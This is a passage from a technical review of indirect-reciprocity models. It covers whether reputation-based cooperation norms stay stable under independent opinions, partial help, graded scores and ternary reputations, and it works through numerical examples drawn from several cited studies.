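Simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues come closest to testing the deduction. In one set, people made their own errors when they judged others, so each had a private list of reputations. These errors could destroy cooperation, but when people sampled one another's opinions often enough, both refusing and punishing norms were stable under the expected conditions. This fits the idea that punishing norms need agreement as much as refusing norms do. However, other members of the population observe each act in their model, so opinions weren't independent to begin with.

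How much agreement a punishing norm needs depends on α, the cost of punishing. In the gossip model with b = 5, c = 1 and an error rate of 0.02, Stern Judging without punishment becomes stable at a gossip duration τ of about 0.11. The same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.35 for the strict punishing norm with β = 3 and α = 1.2. Punishing a person then costs more than helping them, so donors need to be more confident that observers share their bad opinion. If α is only 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.03. But at that threshold donors still punish nearly half of the people they meet, and each person earns about 0.4 points, compared with 2.23 under Stern Judging at its own threshold.

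## Does it help if aid and reputations come in degrees?

Murase and Hilbe recommend studying models in which donors can vary how much they give. Partial help is easy to confuse with graded reputations. With partial help, Alice can give Bob 60% of the usual help, which costs her 0.6c and gives him 0.6b. With graded reputations, Charlie can rate Alice 0.6 out of 1 instead of calling her good or bad, but Alice may still have to choose between helping fully and refusing.

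Murase and Hilbe's proof for independent opinions covers reputations with any number of grades, but not partial help.

### A small cut in help

In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) make both help and reputations continuous. Every opinion is a number from 0 to 1, and a donor can give any share of full help. An observer rates the donor using the share given and the observer's existing opinions of the donor and the recipient.

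They adapt the leading eight by keeping the original verdicts at 0 and 1 and interpolating between them. Under continuous Simple Standing, donors give a share equal to their opinion of the recipient, and observers rate them by

new rating = 1 − z(1 − y),

where y is the share given and z is the observer's opinion of the recipient. If Alice gives Bob 60% of full help and Charlie rates Bob at 0.5, then Charlie rates Alice at 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

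The analysis starts with a population in which everyone has a rating of 1 and gives full help. One mutant then gives slightly less. Lee and colleagues treat the effects of this change as proportional to its size, which is accurate only for small changes. Two sensitivities matter most:

- A is how far a donor's reputation falls for each unit of help withheld from a well-regarded recipient.
- B is how far other people's help falls for each unit of reputation lost.

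Suppose that A and B are both 0.9 and Alice withholds a tenth of full help. Her reputation falls by 0.09, and the help she receives falls by 0.081. With b = 5 and c = 1, she saves 0.1 points and loses 0.405. If a share k of an earlier fall in reputation carries over to the next judgement, the loss builds up, and the general condition for the mutant to do worse is

b/c > (1 − k) / (A × B).

With k = 0, the threshold in this example is 1.23. If A and B were both 0.4, the threshold would be 6.25, and Alice would gain by giving less even at b/c = 5. Observers who change their minds slowly don't raise the threshold. If they move only halfway towards each new verdict, A falls by half but k rises from 0 to 0.5, and the two effects cancel.

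The same condition applies to mutants who judge others slightly more harshly. Donors give according to their opinions, so a mutant who undervalues everyone gives less. Under Simple Standing, a mutant who rates perfect helpers at 0.98 saves 0.02 points by giving less but loses 0.10.

To check the predicted threshold, Lee and colleagues simulated 50 people, half of whom judged slightly more harshly than the rest. Each bystander saw each act with probability 0.4, so about 19 people observed each act. The simulated threshold matched the prediction when observers read every act correctly. When they sometimes misread acts, b/c had to be higher, and higher still if people saw fewer acts.

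### Why it matters who approves of helping Bob

Meeting the threshold isn't enough to sustain cooperation. Image Scoring and all the leading eight have A = B = 1 and k = 0, so for each of them the condition is b > c. Yet Image Scoring can't sustain cooperation when there are errors, and Stern Judging fails when people judge the same acts separately.

A norm must also let small slips in reputation fade. In the 2021 analysis, whether they do depends on whether observers approve when a good donor helps a badly regarded recipient. Observers approve under L1, L3, L4 and L7 but disapprove under L2, L5, L6 and L8, so slips grow under the latter four norms.

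Suppose that everyone's reputation slips from 1 to 0.9. Donors now give 90% of full help. Under Image Scoring, observers rate them at 0.9, so reputations stay there. Under Stern Judging, observers mark donors down for withholding help and also for giving so much to people with imperfect reputations. Ratings fall to 0.82, then to 0.70, and soon reach 0.5.

This first analysis cannot separate Simple Standing from Image Scoring because the two norms respond identically to a single small change. They differ when two changes occur together. If a donor withholds some help from a recipient who has lost some reputation, Simple Standing partly excuses the donor, and Image Scoring doesn't. *A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2022) therefore adds the squares and products of small changes, which the earlier paper left out.

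The table shows how far ratings are from 1 after one round and after ten rounds of everyone judging everyone else again. The starting distance is 0.1. The values are calculated from the interpolated norms, assuming everybody has the same reputation.

| Norm | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.082 | 0.032 |
| Simple Standing (L3) | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| L4 | 0.099 | 0.091 |
| Staying (L7) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
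| Image Scoring | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Stern Judging (L6) | 0.180 | 0.500 |

Simulations with 50 people gave the same result. Opinions started at random values between 0.9 and 1, and recovered under L1 and Simple Standing but hardly at all under L4. Under Staying and Image Scoring, ratings stayed below 1. L4 and Staying fail because observers disapprove when a badly regarded donor helps a badly regarded recipient. Lee and colleagues conclude that for reputations to recover, observers should approve of help to people with bad reputations, whatever the donor's reputation. Recovery is fastest under L1 because badly regarded donors are also supposed to help badly regarded recipients.

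Even then, recovery is slow. Under Simple Standing, a slip of 0.1 takes about ten rounds to halve and about twenty more to halve again. If errors keep occurring, the average slip settles at roughly the square root of the error rate, so an error rate of 0.01% lowers reputations by about 1%. Two-valued Simple Standing magnifies errors by the same amount when each act has one observer.

The 2022 paper examines only whether a population that shares one norm recovers from mistakes. It includes no mutants and does not use b or c.

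### Harsher judges

*Second-order effects of mutation in continuous indirect reciprocity* (Mun and Baek, 2023) reintroduces mutants. In the first-order equations, a fixed share of slightly harsher judges does unlimited damage to reputations under L1, L3, L4, L7 and Image Scoring. These norms don't restore reputations at first order, so the effects of harsh judgments accumulate.

With the second-order terms included, the damage under Simple Standing is limited, and reputations settle somewhat below 1. Under Image Scoring, still nothing stops the decline, and Mun and Baek found that one kind of harsher mutant eventually brings every reputation down to zero.

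However, the condition for mutants to earn less than residents hardly changes from b > c. Mun and Baek simulated a population of 50 with a single mutant who rated perfect helpers 0.02 too low. The residents followed norms ranging from Image Scoring to Simple Standing, with a little generosity added to each, and everybody saw every act. The mutant earned less than the residents unless c was almost as large as b.

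Excusing a justified refusal therefore affects how much damage mutants do more than it affects whether they gain. Mun and Baek's formula predicts the damage only roughly, and it fails for L2, L5, L6 and L8, where small errors grow by themselves.

### Close variants and distant ones

These results concern local stability, meaning that a mutant whose norm differs only slightly from the residents' earns less than they do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make a norm an ESS.

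The analysis also starts with everybody giving full help, so a mutant can give less but not more, which limits the close variants it can test. An ALLC player does exactly what the residents do and earns the same, as in other models without errors.

Errors turn this tie into an advantage for ALLC. Suppose that observers follow continuous Simple Standing and that errors lower every new rating by 0.0001. The residents' reputations settle at 0.99, so they give one another 99% of full help and earn 3.96 with b = 5 and c = 1. A lone ALLC mutant has a reputation of 0.9999 and earns 4.00. A mutant only slightly more generous than the residents also does better than they do, but by less.

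The problem arises even though everyone in this calculation agrees about reputations. The residents withhold a little help from people whose reputations are still nearly perfect, and observers hardly excuse them for it. If Alice and her observers all rate Bob at 0.99, each unit of help she withholds saves her 1 point and loses her 4.95. Withholding help benefits her only if Bob's reputation is below c/b, or 0.2, and then she does best to give him nothing. With these interpolated norms, a donor does worse by giving in proportion to reputation than by using a sharp cut-off.

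### One best gift for everybody

Now suppose each act has one observer, so opinions are independent. Murase and Hilbe's straight-line argument covers donors who either help or refuse. Extending it to partial help is a deduction from their model that none of these papers reports.

Let F(y) be the help that Alice can expect from Charlie, as a share of full help, after he sees her give a share y to Bob. Charlie's reaction may depend on what he thinks of Bob, so F(y) is an average over his possible opinions. Alice's own opinion of Bob tells her nothing about Charlie's, which means that this average is the same for every recipient. Her payoff from each gift is

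bF(y) − cy,

and a gift that is best for one recipient is best for them all.

This gift may be anywhere between nothing and full help, unlike in the original proof. Under the continuous versions of Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Image Scoring, F is a straight line, so the best gift is still all or nothing. But suppose observers give most of their approval for the first part of a gift, with F(y) = 2y − y². With b = 5 and c = 1, Alice does best by giving everyone 90% of full help, which earns her 4.05, compared with 4.00 for giving everyone full help. If she instead gives 100% to people she regards highly and 80% to an equal number of others, her average gift is still 90%, but she earns only 4.00.

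So residents who vary their gifts according to reputation can't earn more than a mutant who gives everyone the best amount. A population of such mutants isn't stable either, because nobody in it responds to reputations. As with punishment, the only possible ESS is a population that never gives.

The random-helper argument also applies to mutants who choose their gifts at random, in the same proportions as the residents give them. As before, these arguments cover only populations with at most two strategies.

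This is consistent with the finding that the number of observers doesn't affect the b/c threshold. In the equations of Lee and colleagues, the share of acts people see changes only how fast opinions settle. But the population starts with everyone rating everyone at 1, so people have no differences between recipients to disagree about. The threshold therefore shows that a small cut in help to everybody doesn't benefit the person who makes it, but not that Alice should give less to the people she rates lower, as conditional cooperation requires. Giving them less benefits her only if her opinions are correlated with those of her observers.

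### Scores that absorb mistakes

In their 2023 study, Schmid and colleagues add graded reputations to the leading eight but keep help all or nothing. Each person gives everyone else a score from −5 to 5. An act that is good under the norm raises the donor's score by one, and a bad act lowers it by one. Anyone with a score of at least 0 counts as good when people decide whom to help and how to judge an act.

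A single mistake now matters much less. If Alice always helps good recipients, her score with Charlie is usually 5, and he regards her as bad only after marking her down six more times than up. If he misreads 5% of acts, he regards her as bad about once in 47 million observations, compared with once in 20 if there were only two reputations.

Schmid and colleagues tested each of the leading eight against ALLC and ALLD in populations of 50, with b = 5, c = 1 and a 5% chance of misreading an act. Each bystander saw an act with probability 0.9, so an act had about 43 observers. They assumed mutations were rare.

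L1, L2 and L7 each prevailed more than 80% of the time, and L8 almost 70%. When there were just two reputations, only L2 did that well. People cooperated in nearly 90% of games under the three most successful norms, and they still cooperated in more than 80% when observers misread one act in ten.

L3 to L6 still lost to unconditional defectors (ALLD), because under these norms a defector earns approval by refusing to help another defector, and finer scores don't change that. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a norm must not be "gullible" in this way.

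The scores don't make it harder for ALLC to enter. In the simulations, ALLC and each of the leading eight replaced each other about as often as neutral mutants would. L1, L2, L7 and L8 did well mainly because they could displace ALLD after cooperation had collapsed. Each contest included only three strategies, so the simulations left out the rival norms that can displace L1 or L2.

Cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of reputation grades, and L2's share of the time fell from 89% with two reputations to 46% with three. Schmid and colleagues explain that a long scale protects good reputations but also makes people slower to correct a mistaken opinion, so they may help defectors for too long. If everyone begins with a bad reputation, followers of L7 and L8 can never improve theirs, because they can earn a good reputation only by helping someone who has one.

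### A buffer for cheats

A scale that tolerates observers' mistakes also tolerates a donor who occasionally refuses on purpose. Schmid and colleagues didn't include such a mutant, but its payoff can be calculated from their rules. Suppose that nearly everybody has a good reputation and that the mutant refuses a fixed share of recipients, chosen at random. The table shows the share that gives the mutant the highest payoff when b = 5, c = 1 and observers misread 5% of acts.

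| Number of grades | An observer regards a constant helper as bad | Best share to refuse | This mutant earns | ALLC earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (−1 to 1) | once in 380 | 5% | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| 7 (−3 to 3) | once in 130,000 | 21% | 4.16 | 4.00 |
| 11 (−5 to 5) | once in 47 million | 29% | 4.25 | 4.00 |

On the 11-grade scale, a mutant can refuse more than a quarter of the people it meets and keep a good reputation with more than 99% of observers. It earns 0.25 points more than the residents, who earn about as much as ALLC players. A norm that uses this scale is therefore not an ESS, even if everyone has the same opinions. As such mutants spread, fewer people act on reputations, and plain defection eventually becomes advantageous.

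The number of observers makes little difference to this calculation, because the result depends on what one observer sees over time. For the same reason, scores can reduce the harm done by independent opinions. Under two-valued Simple Standing with one observer per act and a 2% error rate, ALLC earns 0.4 points more than the residents because the residents refuse to help one person in eight. If people keep 11-grade scores and start with good opinions, they hardly ever refuse, so ALLC has almost no advantage. It then has to spread by drift, which is much slower. This is also a deduction, because the simulations gave each act dozens of observers.

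Murase and Hilbe's straight-line argument doesn't apply directly to these scores, because Charlie's new score for Alice depends on his old one. That is why refusing 29% of recipients can yield a higher payoff than refusing all or none. Their random-helper argument does apply, so scores can't produce an ESS of conditional cooperation when opinions are independent.

### Good, neutral and bad

With a third reputation, a norm can also prescribe more responses to a lapse. Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, studied third-order norms with three reputations, which they call good, neutral and bad. In their model, everyone agrees about reputations and help is all or nothing. They didn't assume that neutral lies between the other two.

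With three reputations there are 33,061,685,760 distinct norms, compared with 2,080 for two. Murase and colleagues used a supercomputer to check every one. They set the rates of failed help and wrong assessment at 0.1% each, required people to help in at least 99% of games, and compared the residents' payoff with that of every mutant who used a different action rule. They found that 2,067,861 norms, about one in 16,000, passed at every b/c they tried from 1.1 to 10. The leading eight are one in 260 of the norms with two reputations.

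Like the leading eight, all of these norms include a way to punish defectors and a way for them to regain a good reputation. But under some, a bad person has to become neutral before becoming good, and under others, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient loses some standing. That donor has more to lose when b is high, so refusing bad recipients can become unattractive. Some norms excluded from the search's final set were stable at one b/c but not at a higher one for this kind of reason.

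The mutants in this search shared the residents' assessment rule, so the 2,067,861 norms resist mutants who act differently but may not resist those who judge differently. Their stability also depends on public reputations. Alice can treat good, neutral and bad recipients differently without being worse off because she knows that her observers give each recipient the same reputation she does. Murase and Hilbe show that she can't know this when each act has only one observer, and that none of these norms is then an ESS.
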